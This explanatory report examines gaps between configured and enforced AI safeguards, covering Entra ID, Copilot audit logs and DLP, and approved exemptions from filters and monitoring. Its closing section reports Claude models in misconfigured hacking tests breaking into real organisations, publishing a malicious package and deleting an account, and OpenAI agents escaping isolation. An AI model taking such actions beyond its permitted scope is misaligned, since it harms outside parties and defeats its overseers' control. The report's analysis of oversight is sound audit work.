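Mollema points out that Global Administrators of the identity system can grant themselves rights over their organisation's Azure subscriptions. Azure's AI services run inside those subscriptions. The insurer's would include the model deployment, the document search and the storage that holds the files.

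An intruder who had become Global Administrator could have opened the confidential documents directly, loosened a model's filters or stopped the collection of activity logs, and Azure would have treated each step as authorised. Neither Mollema nor Microsoft has reported such an attack, but it would have required no other flaw. The identity check, the customer's filter settings and the activity logs all rely on Entra ID to establish who may change them, so one fault there can defeat all three.

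Anthropic's own classifiers on Claude would have stayed on because the insurer's administrator cannot switch them off, but they do not protect confidential files.

Microsoft has since introduced an AI administrator role, so people who manage its Copilot assistant no longer need to be Global Administrators. This reduces the damage from a stolen account, but it would have done little against the 2025 fault, which let an outsider impersonate any Global Administrator the tenant still had. Microsoft is also extending Entra identities to companies' AI agents, so more AI systems will depend on the same service.

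### Retiring the tokens

Microsoft was already trying to remove this kind of access when Mollema reported the fault. *Enhancing Microsoft 365 security by eliminating high-privilege access* (Kannan, 2025), published six days earlier, described the problem as services that can impersonate users "without providing any proof of user context". Kannan, a Microsoft security executive, wrote that more than 200 engineers had helped fix over 1,000 such cases and that the company had deprecated the old protocols behind them. The post does not name Actor tokens, but Mollema takes it to be about the same practices and objects that Microsoft did not disclose how many services still used them.

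After the disclosure, Tom Gallagher of Microsoft's Security Response Center said that the company had "accelerated the remediation work underway to decommission this legacy protocol usage", according to Practical 365. By November 2025, Microsoft described its programme to reduce high-privilege access as 78% complete. It was also checking more than 94% of its internal Entra ID tokens with standard software, which lowers the risk of a service checking them incorrectly.

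It is hard to estimate the remaining risk from these percentages, because one neglected interface was enough to expose nearly every tenant and may have handled only a tiny share of the traffic. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) similarly says that security foundations last only when they are "continuously validated, not periodically audited". Neither that post nor the summary of the July 2026 progress report mentions Actor tokens.

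Mollema's later conference slides, *Hacking Every Entra ID Tenant With Actor Tokens*, report that Exchange Online and SharePoint Online, Microsoft's document service, no longer accept Actor tokens, and that use of the tokens behind the scenes "seems to be further reduced". As an outsider, Mollema can test whether a service accepts Actor tokens from him, but he cannot count how many Microsoft's services still send one another.

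Microsoft has also closed the Azure AD Graph to customers' applications but not to its own. It planned to cut off customers' applications in early September 2025 and promised further notice before the change affected its own, according to *Important Update*, a post on Microsoft's Entra blog (krbash, 2025). *Evolving ROADtools* (Mollema) reports that customers' applications did lose access that quarter, while Microsoft's continued to work.

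Microsoft had partly documented another gap in Conditional Access, which affected rules that cover all resources with one or more exclusions. Mollema found that the gap was much larger than the documentation suggested and that the recommended workaround did not work, so customers who followed it could still have been exposed. Microsoft is now changing this behaviour, and customers whose tenants it has not yet moved can switch to the corrected version themselves.

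## Microsoft 365 Copilot: policies and logs that did not work as configured

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails, documents and chats. Each customer company sets its own policies, and Microsoft's software is supposed to enforce them and log what Copilot reads. Between July 2025 and January 2026, a security specialist, a research team and Microsoft's customers each reported a case in which the software failed to do so, even though the settings looked correct.

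### Label, rule and log

Microsoft says Copilot runs every prompt with the permissions of the person who typed it, so it should not show employees anything they could not open themselves. Many companies also want to keep Copilot from using some files that employees can open. A personnel manager needs to read redundancy plans, for example, but the company may not want an AI assistant to summarise them.

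A sensitivity label marks a file or email as confidential, and can also encrypt it and limit what each reader may do with it. Copilot generally summarises an encrypted item only for users who have the EXTRACT usage right, which allows them to copy its text. But Microsoft explains that whoever encrypts an item always keeps every usage right, so Copilot can always return the item's text to that person.

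Administrators cannot tell any of this from a label's name. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) advises them to check which usage rights a label grants and whether a *data loss prevention (DLP) rule* covers Copilot. Such a rule lists certain labels, and Copilot is not supposed to process anything that carries them. Copilot may still cite the item as a source, but it should not use the content.

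According to Microsoft, the rule does not cover calendar invitations, emails sent before 1 January 2025 or the contents of files that users upload with a prompt, and changes can take four hours to reach Copilot. It also used to cover files only if they were stored in SharePoint or OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage services. In February 2026, Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced that the rule would extend to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files stored anywhere, including on a user's own computer. Topedia's *Microsoft Purview DLP restrictions for Copilot will soon cover additional storage locations* (2026) gave June as the expected end of the rollout.

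Microsoft states in its documentation that each Copilot record in the *audit log* refers to "all resources" Copilot accessed to answer a request, with their labels and details of any policy that blocked access. In a 2025 version of the same page, Microsoft also promised a reference to every resource. Customers who have auditing switched on need no further setup for Copilot.

### Files missing from the audit log

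On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security-training company, was using Copilot to generate log entries for a product test when he found that some were missing. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that Copilot could summarise a file without the log recording the access. Korman could make this happen with any file by having Copilot leave out the link to it. Because he first found the problem by accident, other users had probably caused gaps without meaning to.

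An auditor who read only the settings would have seen that auditing was on, and the log would have looked normal because it still recorded other Copilot requests. Korman exposed the fault with a *negative test*, a deliberate attempt to do something a control should block or record. He knew which file Copilot had just read, so he could check whether the log had an entry for it.

Korman reported the fault to Microsoft the same day. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft still listed the case as one it was trying to reproduce. On 2 August the company told Korman it would release the full fix on 17 August. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, had already described the problem at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, according to heise's *AI assistant*. The fault therefore lasted at least a year. Nobody has published an estimate of how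 many records are missing.

Korman asked when Microsoft would issue a CVE number, which identifies a flaw in a public catalogue. Microsoft answered that it issues them "when customers need to take action to stay protected", and that this fix would reach customers automatically. Korman objected that this was not Microsoft's policy. As heise notes, the company had promised in 2024 to issue CVE numbers for critical cloud flaws even when customers did not need to act.

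Microsoft then said it had rated the flaw "important", not "critical". Korman concedes that this reason is consistent with the policy, though he disagrees with it. The reason also fits Microsoft's handling of the Actor token fault, which received a CVE number weeks later even though customers had nothing to install. On 14 August Microsoft told Korman that it did not plan to disclose the logging fault to customers.

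This account of the exchange comes from Korman, and his post is the only report listed under *Incident 1218* in the AI Incident Database. However, the post quotes Microsoft's messages, and Microsoft is unlikely to have rated and fixed a fault that did not exist.

### Four actions in Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building custom AI assistants, or agents, that can answer questions from company data. Microsoft publishes a list of the administrative actions it logs in Copilot Studio. It states that this logging is "enabled by default on all tenants" and that customers cannot turn it off, but the same page excludes tenants under FedRAMP, the US government's authorisation programme for cloud services.

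In August 2025, researchers at Datadog noticed that some of the listed actions were missing from the log. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes how they tested this. They created an agent and did four things that should each have left a record:

- changed how users sign in to it
- changed its settings for App Insights, a monitoring service that can log conversations
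- shared it with other users
- published it

After 30 minutes, the log recorded the agent's creation and some general activity, but none of the four actions. The researchers waited 24 hours in case the entries were late, and still found none.

The record of the agent's creation showed that the log was running and that the researchers were looking in the right place. The long wait made delay an unlikely explanation for the missing records. Customers can run a similar check on Copilot itself. *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer* (Bertram, 2026) recommends sending one harmless, made-up prompt and confirming that it left a record.

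The missing entries could have concealed a serious leak. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have opened it to anonymous users and stopped the logging of its conversations, and the audit log would have shown neither change. The usual records of Copilot conversations would not have covered the anonymous users, because Microsoft creates those records only for signed-in users. Datadog did not report any case of this.

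Microsoft reproduced the problem in September, rated it "important" and fixed it by 5 October. Datadog retested in October and found records of all four actions. Datadog had also reported a fifth missing event, but Microsoft replied that this one was logging as intended and changed the documentation. That may be what Microsoft intended, but the log records no more of that event than before, and an auditor who compares it with the new documentation will find no discrepancy.

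In November, Datadog found that two of the four records, those for changes to sign-in and App Insights, had become unreliable again. Microsoft said in December that it was developing another fix, due on 15 January. On 16 January, one of the two events was appearing some of the time. On 2 March 2026, Microsoft replied that its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Datadog published its findings eight days later and wrote that the problem remained.

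Both companies may have reported their tests accurately, since a short test can easily miss an intermittent fault. If the log randomly missed one change in three, for example, every change would be recorded in about 30% of three-change tests but in less than 2% of ten-change tests. The fault might also affect only some tenants.

The October retest was sound, but it was evidence only about October. An auditor who closed the case then would have missed the *regression*, the return of a fault after a fix. The same fault may also cause customers' own alerts to fail. Datadog recommends alerts based on the two unreliable events, which it describes in the same post as "now logging correctly", but these alerts won't fire when the events aren't logged.

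### Telling customers about gaps in old logs

Microsoft's fixes ensured the log recorded later events but could not restore the missing entries. For example, a company might suspect that an employee who left in the spring of 2025 used Copilot to read its customer list. If the log shows no such access, an investigator who does not know about Korman's discovery may take this as evidence that the employee did nothing wrong.

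Pistachio points out that companies also use audit logs in lawsuits and to comply with HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. Microsoft's explanation was that customers had no action to take. They had nothing to install, but they could have reopened investigations that had relied on the absence of a log entry.

Companies could also have used a separate tool, eDiscovery, to search the text of prompts and answers, which the audit log does not contain. That search might still have found a summary of the customer list, provided the company had not deleted the conversation. For the Copilot Studio gap, Datadog Security Labs published searches of sign-ins and general activity that can at least show who was using the tool. These searches stop working as old records expire, so a late notice is less useful.

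After the fix, Microsoft could have issued a short notice giving the type of record, the dates and the circumstances in which entries went missing, even if it could not say which records were missing from which customer's log. Administrators who receive many vague warnings may stop reading them, but these details would have made the notice specific. A notice before the fix would have told dishonest employees how to avoid the log. That is a good reason to wait for the fix but not to stay silent afterwards, and Bargury had already described the problem in public.

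Microsoft's "important" rating reflects its own view of how dangerous the flaw was, but only customers know whether they relied on the log when dismissing someone or reporting to a regulator. Providers should therefore tell customers when past logs are incomplete, even if the fault is fixed and its severity rating is modest.

### Confidential emails in Sent Items and Drafts

On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising emails with a confidential label despite an active data loss prevention (DLP) rule against it. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes the service advisory of 3 February, in which Microsoft attributed the fault to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not seem to be affected.

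Microsoft began releasing a fix in early February. On 10 February it said the release was still under way and that it expected to finish by its next update, due on 24 February. The company did not disclose how many customers the fault affected, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*. The advisory also appeared on a support site for NHS staff in England. The NHS said no patient information had been exposed, TahawulTech reported.

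It is unclear how long the rule had been failing. itelio's *Microsoft Purview* (2025) reproduces a notice in which Microsoft scheduled the rule's extension to emails for June to September 2025. If the fault was there from the start, it lasted for months. The preview version produced no alerts or audit records, so customers had to test it to find out whether it worked.

An auditor who checked the settings in January would have found the labels in place and the rule switched on. A test would have exposed the fault only if it used an email in an affected folder. After the fix had reached its tenant, Office 365 for IT Pros sent an email about a fictitious "Project Bunny" with a confidential label and asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content, which shows only that the repaired rule worked. In January, the same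 test with an email in the inbox would probably also have passed, without revealing the fault in Sent Items.

A refusal or an empty answer can also mislead the tester. Practical 365's *Blocking Access to File Content in Different Ways* describes an earlier test of a different setting, in which Copilot's chat did not find some labelled documents until Microsoft's search index had updated. Bertram avoids this problem by asking the same question before and after creating the rule, which shows that Copilot could reach the document before the rule existed.

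ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* quotes Microsoft's public reply that the fault gave nobody "access to information they weren't already authorized to see". The users had written the emails themselves, and there are no reports of Copilot showing them to anyone else. That makes the fault much less serious than a leak between colleagues.

But Microsoft's reply does not address the complaint, because the rule is meant to keep Copilot from processing material that the user is allowed to read. Copilot works with the user's permissions, so Microsoft could have given the same reply even if the rule had never blocked an email. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* similarly argues that the question was whether the AI had permission to process the emails, not whether the user had permission to see them.

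Microsoft conceded that the behaviour "did not meet our intended Copilot experience" but said that its data protection policies had "remained intact". That is true of how the policies were configured but not of how they were enforced, since Copilot processed emails that they should have excluded.

Ordinary encryption would not have kept Copilot away from users' own confidential emails, because users who encrypt an email they wrote always keep the EXTRACT right. Copilot cannot read emails protected with Microsoft's Double Key Encryption. Customers who did not use it depended on the DLP rule, which failed in the two folders where users' own confidential emails are usually kept.

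Prior authorisation is less reassuring for shared files. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) reports that many employees can open far more than their employer intended, through old group memberships and sites shared with the whole company. Bargury told John that Zenity had seen "many cases" of AI agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had access. Zenity sells tools to monitor such agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but Microsoft also calls oversharing one of the most common risks of introducing Copilot. A company with loose permissions may be relying on the DLP rule to make up for them.

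### Labels in different applications

Some coverage of the fault suggested that Microsoft had warned customers about this kind of inconsistency. According to Microsoft documentation quoted in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (Willing, 2026), content excluded from Copilot in certain Office applications "remains available to Microsoft 365 Copilot for other scenarios", including Teams and Copilot Chat.

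However, that warning concerns a different control. Practical 365's *New Sensitivity Label Setting Prevents Transmission of Data to Microsoft Content Services* discusses a label setting that stops Office applications from sending a file's content to Microsoft for analysis. The customers affected in January had a DLP rule, which Microsoft says does cover Copilot Chat, so the warning does not excuse the fault.

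The label setting is also easy to overlook because the web portal for editing labels does not show it. Administrators can view or change it only with PowerShell, a command-line tool (Office 365 for IT Pros, *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services*, 2026). In May 2026 Microsoft announced that it would extend the setting from some to all of the connected features that analyse content in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The setting also disables classic Outlook's warnings about possible DLP violations, although Microsoft's servers still check for violations.

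Microsoft documents other differences between applications. A DLP rule cannot stop Channel Agent, an assistant for group discussions in Teams, from summarising labelled files. Channel Agent checks only the permissions of the person who asks, so its answer may reveal a file's content to channel members who cannot open it. In the Edge browser, Copilot can use encrypted text from an open page even if the user lacks the EXTRACT right, unless the company also applies DLP to Edge. Because of these exceptions, a company that tells its staff "Copilot cannot read confidential files" would be wrong even if every control worked as documented.

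Microsoft's ready-made policy "Protect sensitive M365 Copilot interactions" checks users' prompts for sensitive information. Its name can mislead, because the policy starts in simulation mode and logs such prompts without blocking them until an administrator changes that setting.

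## Approved exemptions from content filters and abuse monitoring

Customers can set the filters on Azure's AI models to flag harmful text without blocking it, but for the main categories of harm they need Microsoft's approval first. With that approval they can also switch the filters off altogether. A separate approval stops Microsoft's employees from reading a customer's prompts to look for misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic also agree not to keep some customers' prompts on file. The companies describe these approved exemptions publicly, but it is much harder to find out how much traffic they cover.

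### Azure's filters

The filters, which Microsoft now calls guardrails, check each prompt and answer for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate what they find as safe, low, medium or high. By default they block anything rated medium or high. Microsoft trained and tested the text filters in eight languages and warns that their quality may vary in others.

Other filters look for jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model break its rules) and for copyrighted text or code in the model's answers. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, a filter that detects instructions hidden in documents by third parties is off by default. If the insurer had built its assistant on an OpenAI model from Azure, it would have had to switch that filter on, even though the assistant routinely reads documents.

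Any customer can loosen the four harm filters to block only high-severity content and can switch off the jailbreak filter. Microsoft requires approval only to turn a harm filter off or make it flag content without blocking it. A count of approved customers would therefore exclude those who weakened the defaults in ways that don't require approval.

Microsoft accepts applications for these exemptions only from customers and partners that its account teams manage or that belong to an eligible programme. According to its guide to the older Foundry portal, customers cannot currently become managed. A small clinic might therefore be unable to apply, even with a good medical reason.

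Some requests go unfiltered without any approval. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that if the filtering system is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering. The response carries the usual success code, and only an error message in its filtering details shows that the check did not run. Microsoft presumably does not want a filter outage to stop every customer's application. It advises developers to look for the error, which lets them discard unfiltered responses.

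The error message is also unusually good evidence of the enforced property, because it concerns an individual request. The insurer could count these messages in its March responses to learn how many answers had gone out unchecked. The settings page would not give that number or show which requests carried their own filter configuration, which overrides the deployment's.

Microsoft also suggests a negative test, in which customers send a prompt that should exceed a threshold and confirm that the service blocks it. A successful test does not rule out a later outage.

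### Abuse monitoring without human review

Microsoft's abuse monitoring looks for patterns such as frequent severe content and repeated jailbreak attempts. AI models review suspicious samples without storing the text. People review them when the automated review is unavailable or its confidence is too low. If they confirm abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

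Microsoft keeps prompts and answers for human review in a separate store in each geography. Reviewers can open only material that was flagged or is part of a suspicious pattern, and they need a manager's approval each time. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers also work there. Microsoft gives no retention period on its current privacy page, but a respondent on its question-and-answer forum said in February 2025 that it was up to 30 days.

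Customers approved for *modified abuse monitoring* are exempt from this storage and from human review. Microsoft offers the exemption to eligible customers who handle highly sensitive data or have no right to let Microsoft store it. It warns that without human review, detection of abuse "may be less accurate". This is unsurprising, since people handle the cases that are hardest for the software. The software may miss an abuser or wrongly flag a legitimate customer. Microsoft tells exempt customers to be ready to answer its notices if they want to avoid an interruption, and it may also ask them to accept human review again. The criteria for an exemption may be stricter for some advanced models.

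Microsoft sometimes describes an approved exemption as turning abuse monitoring "off", which is misleading because it also says automated review "may still be conducted". An exempt customer's prompts may therefore get some monitoring or none, so an auditor could not safely report either that Microsoft monitors all use or that it does not monitor these customers.

Customers confirm the exemption with the `ContentLogging` setting, which covers only storage and does not show whether automated review is running. Microsoft's records of managers approving reviewers' access would be closer to evidence of enforcement, if an auditor could see them.

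### Zero data retention

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and longer if the law requires it or to protect its services or other people from harm. Customers need its approval for the alternatives:

| Arrangement | Content kept for monitoring | Review by OpenAI's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Modified Abuse Monitoring or Zero Data Retention | None | None |
| Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | None; staff see only the type and severity of an alert |
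| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted, on OpenAI's infrastructure | Only if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | Content that classifiers flag | Possible |

OpenAI can move a customer from the first row to one of the last two for particular models if it gives written notice. Even under zero data retention, it keeps images for manual review if its software flags them as possible child sexual abuse, because it has a legal duty to report such material.

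OpenAI's features for uploading files and searching documents can keep data until the customer deletes it, even with zero data retention switched on. If the insurer used these features, OpenAI could still hold its claims files while its settings showed zero retention. A company can also switch off zero data retention for a single project and leave it on for the rest.

Customers may seek an exemption for reasons unrelated to secrecy. OpenAI requires approval for modified monitoring or zero retention before it will store a customer's data outside the United States. A Canadian company that only wants its data kept in Canada must therefore have one of these exemptions, so the exempt group may be larger than the word "exception" suggests.

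Both OpenAI and Anthropic concede that zero retention weakens the detection of misuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing checks for these customers judge each interaction individually, although some serious risks become visible only across several. For example, a person might spread an attack over many harmless-looking requests and several accounts. Anthropic gives the same reason for the 30-day retention it introduced with Fable 5, and adds that criminals sometimes use credentials stolen from a business, which is hard to spot without watching for abnormal traffic. Anthropic was defending a policy that many customers disliked, so it had more reason to admit the weakness than OpenAI, which was promising to keep offering zero retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*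 (2026) contrasts OpenAI's promise with Anthropic's policy.

Anthropic announced a compromise in September 2026. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the logs can stay in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen credentials or serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. It sends warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate, and no Anthropic employee needs to read the content.

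This works well against a thief or a rogue employee, whom the customer wants to catch, but badly if the customer's management is behind the misuse. OpenAI's design handles that case better because OpenAI also receives a limited signal and can act on it. Anthropic does not explain in its post whether it would also receive such a signal.

Until the new system is ready, eligible customers get zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. In the same post, Anthropic writes that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it immediately is "not sufficient". By its own reasoning, its monitoring of these customers is inadequate in the meantime. Anthropic may have judged them trustworthy enough for the risk to be small, but someone could still steal their credentials.

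The new safeguards will also cover Claude on Amazon Bedrock and on Google's Agent Platform, where customers can keep the logs in their own Amazon or Google storage. These terms, like AWS's temporary zero retention, apply to Claude and not to Amazon's and Google's own models.

Anthropic states that these options do not change Claude's behaviour, whereas Microsoft's modified guardrails let through text that the filters would otherwise block. Special access to a model also does not by itself mean that Anthropic has relaxed any safeguard for the customer. For example, FIS, a financial technology company, writes in Anthropic's post that it tests Anthropic's most advanced models on its own systems through a programme called Project Glasswing.

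Microsoft and OpenAI explain how customers qualify for exemptions but don't say how many have them. Anthropic says it designed its new system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important to the financial system. That is the number of customers who gave advice, not the number who are exempt. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that these advisers are a self-selected group of large buyers.

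### Microsoft's reviews of the Israeli military's use of Azure

In 2025 Microsoft twice investigated whether Israel's defence ministry was breaking its terms of service, and reached different conclusions. The first review followed press reports and employees' concerns that the military was using Azure and Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza. On 15 May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence of such use, or of any breach of its terms. The company and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents.

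Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. It did not mention the contents of the ministry's files on Azure, which it has since said it does not read in this type of investigation. Fortune reported that Microsoft did not answer when asked whether it or the outside firm had consulted the Israeli military.

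On 6 August the Guardian published a far more specific allegation in *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* (Davies and Abraham, 2025). It reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, had recorded Palestinians' mobile calls in Gaza and the West Bank, millions of them a day, and kept the recordings in a segregated part of Azure customised for the unit. *Israel's Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (Arab News, 2025) summarised a further claim that the unit had used the calls to identify bombing targets. By the Guardian's account, the project dated back to a meeting in late 2021, so it was well under way when Microsoft published its May findings.

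Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate the Guardian's reporting. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the evidence supported "elements" of that reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled the subscriptions concerned. Smith did not say outright that the ministry had broken the terms, but Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, reported that Microsoft had told Israeli officials this.

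The investigators reviewed Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages, but did not open the ministry's files. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

Business records can show how much storage a customer rents, where it is and which AI services the customer pays for, but not what the files contain. A huge store of audio and heavy use of translation would be consistent with phone surveillance, but also with a broadcaster's archive. When Microsoft said in May that it had found "no evidence", it meant none in its interviews and documents, which were unlikely to reveal the contents of a customer's recordings. A provider that keeps its promise not to read customers' content can check a rule about the purpose of their work only if that purpose shows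 up in other records or somebody reveals it.

Abuse monitoring of prompts would not have helped much, because it does not examine stored recordings. Neither Smith nor Microsoft's two official accounts mention whether the ministry had an exemption from this monitoring.

Reading the files on the basis of a newspaper report would have broken a promise that all of Microsoft's customers rely on. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, the company took the less intrusive option of giving the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. A provider can put the burden of proof on the customer this way without opening a file, but only if it already has grounds for suspicion. Disabling the service may not have ended the surveillance, because the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud, according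 to press reports cited by Microsoft.

The summary lists five improvements, including closer review of national-security contracts before Microsoft signs them and a channel through which employees can report concerns anonymously. These may give Microsoft better information, but they give it no new technical means of checking how customers use Azure. A month earlier, the digital-rights group EFF and four other organisations had asked Microsoft to publish the investigation's findings. The summary repeats the September findings and adds few facts about what the ministry did.

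### Exempting customers and publishing how many

Many customers have good reasons for wanting an exemption. Law firms, banks and drug companies often work under rules that limit who may see privileged documents, inside information or reports of side effects, and those rules may exclude a provider's reviewers. Stored prompts can also leak, as DeepSeek's did, and an exemption that stops the provider from keeping logs removes that risk.

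Filters can also block legitimate work. Microsoft rates images of autopsies as medium severity, so its default settings would block them for a forensic pathologist. The pathologist could raise the threshold without approval, but would need approval for images of dismemberment, which Microsoft rates as high severity. A company that screens social media for threats has to send the model the text that the filters are meant to block. Security researchers need to send jailbreaks to find out whether they work, and AI developers remove safeguards for some of their own tests.

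These reasons for granting exemptions are not reasons to conceal how many there are. A provider could publish the share of requests exempt from each control without naming any customers. The share of accounts would be less useful because Microsoft's exemptions favour large customers. Suppose that 200 of a platform's 100,000 accounts are exempt and that each sends 100 times as many requests as an ordinary account. The exempt accounts would be 0.2% of all accounts but would send about 17% of the requests.

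An attacker who knows that 17% of requests escape human review still doesn't know whose credentials to steal, which weakens any objection from providers that such figures would help attackers. If only a few customers have an exemption, an exact figure could reveal something about them, so providers could give a range instead. A more serious worry is that readers would take "exempt" to mean "unmonitored", when automated checks may still apply. Providers can prevent that by reporting filtering, automated review and human review separately. They should also count the customers who loosened a filter without needing approval, since those customers' requests get less protection than the defaults suggest.

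## Claude security tests that were wrongly connected to the internet

When Anthropic tests how well a new Claude model can hack, it switches off the classifiers and monitoring that it uses to stop people misusing released models. In 2026 some of these tests had an open internet connection that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew about, and Claude broke into the systems of real organisations.

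Developers remove the safeguards to learn what the underlying model can do, which helps them decide what protection it needs. The safeguards would also end such a test almost at once. When Anthropic later ran the hacking classifiers of three released models over records of the tests, every classifier flagged the session within the opening instructions. The models under test kept their safety training, but Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes testing without the other safeguards as "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Network isolation was therefore the main barrier preventing a model instructed to attack from reaching outside computers.

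Hacking tests also strain that barrier more than most work does. They favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and developers run them many thousands of times.

### Two companies and an open connection

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve hidden information, the "flag". Irregular, one of Anthropic's outside testing partners, built the environments. In the prompt, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but did not list the systems Claude was allowed to attack.

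Anthropic blames the open connection on a misunderstanding between the two companies and a misconfiguration that neither had noticed. It has not explained what each company thought the other had done. Irregular has said little in public. In July, a spokesperson told Axios that Irregular's own investigation was continuing (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Anthropic's prompt included an assurance about Irregular's environment that neither company had adequately checked.

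Such a check would have had to cover more than the machine Claude started on. In one exercise, that machine had direct internet access. In another, Claude could get online through the machines it was supposed to attack, which had direct access. A tester who tried to open a website from Claude's own machine would have found the first connection but could have missed the second.

Anthropic lists precautions that it or Irregular could have taken, including checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs during the tests, and reviewing transcripts and network logs more thoroughly afterwards. In August Anthropic conceded that its protection had mostly come down to one safeguard, namely how the environment was configured. It had monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it had only run automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards.

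### The four incidents

The incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. Four were attempts at the same exercise and hit the same company.

| Model | Harm | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took administrator control of an outside party's machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information | The model used up its allowance of text |
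| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Got into a real company's database; in the most aggressive run, also downloaded users' data and deleted an account | In that run, the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a security company's credentials to enter its database | The session timed out while the model was preparing another package |
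| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's system | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

Only the last of these ended because the model chose to stop. Opus 4.6 had tried to stop much earlier. It accidentally cut off its own target, saw that it could not finish and used a command meant to end the task. The command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured its testing software, and the model tried to give up seven more times.

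Two of the other models also went off target after getting stuck. The internal model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. Opus 4.7 spent most of its session attacking the right target without finding the flag, then came across a real company whose name was nearly identical to the one Irregular had chosen for the fictional target.

In July, Anthropic managed to contact two of the three affected organisations it then knew about, and neither had detected anything. But PyPI, the public library of Python software where Mythos 5 published its package, automatically removed the package in less than an hour.

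Mythos 5 also caused harm in separate tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, which was its standard practice at the time but no longer is. An auditor comparing the settings with the institute's intentions would therefore have found nothing wrong.

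### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI had disclosed a different one. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Claude, by contrast, used connections that were already open. A check of the settings could have exposed Anthropic's problem, but not the vulnerability in OpenAI's case. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have stayed isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 had joined the attack. In each of Anthropic's runs, a single copy of Claude worked alone. METR's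 president later discussed the OpenAI case before a US Senate subcommittee, in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026).

Anthropic began its own review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests that day. By the next day it had found three incidents. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic says it believed Claude could have reached the internet. To save time, Anthropic had an AI agent search them.

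The search missed a set of transcripts from other tests that had internet access. Anthropic discovered them in August while gathering material for METR. They contained the fourth incident, which involved Opus 4.6 and happened in January. The count of 141,006 was therefore less complete than its precision suggests. It depended on Anthropic knowing which tests could reach the internet, and the incidents had happened because Anthropic didn't know this.

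Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others "of similar or worse severity".

Finding the known incidents again is a useful check because Anthropic already knew the answer, but four cases are very few. A search that misses one incident in five would still find all four about 41% of the time, if misses are independent. The wording also does not rule out milder incidents. In August Anthropic reported that its models had made use of various misconfigurations in its internal test environments but had not compromised anything outside them.

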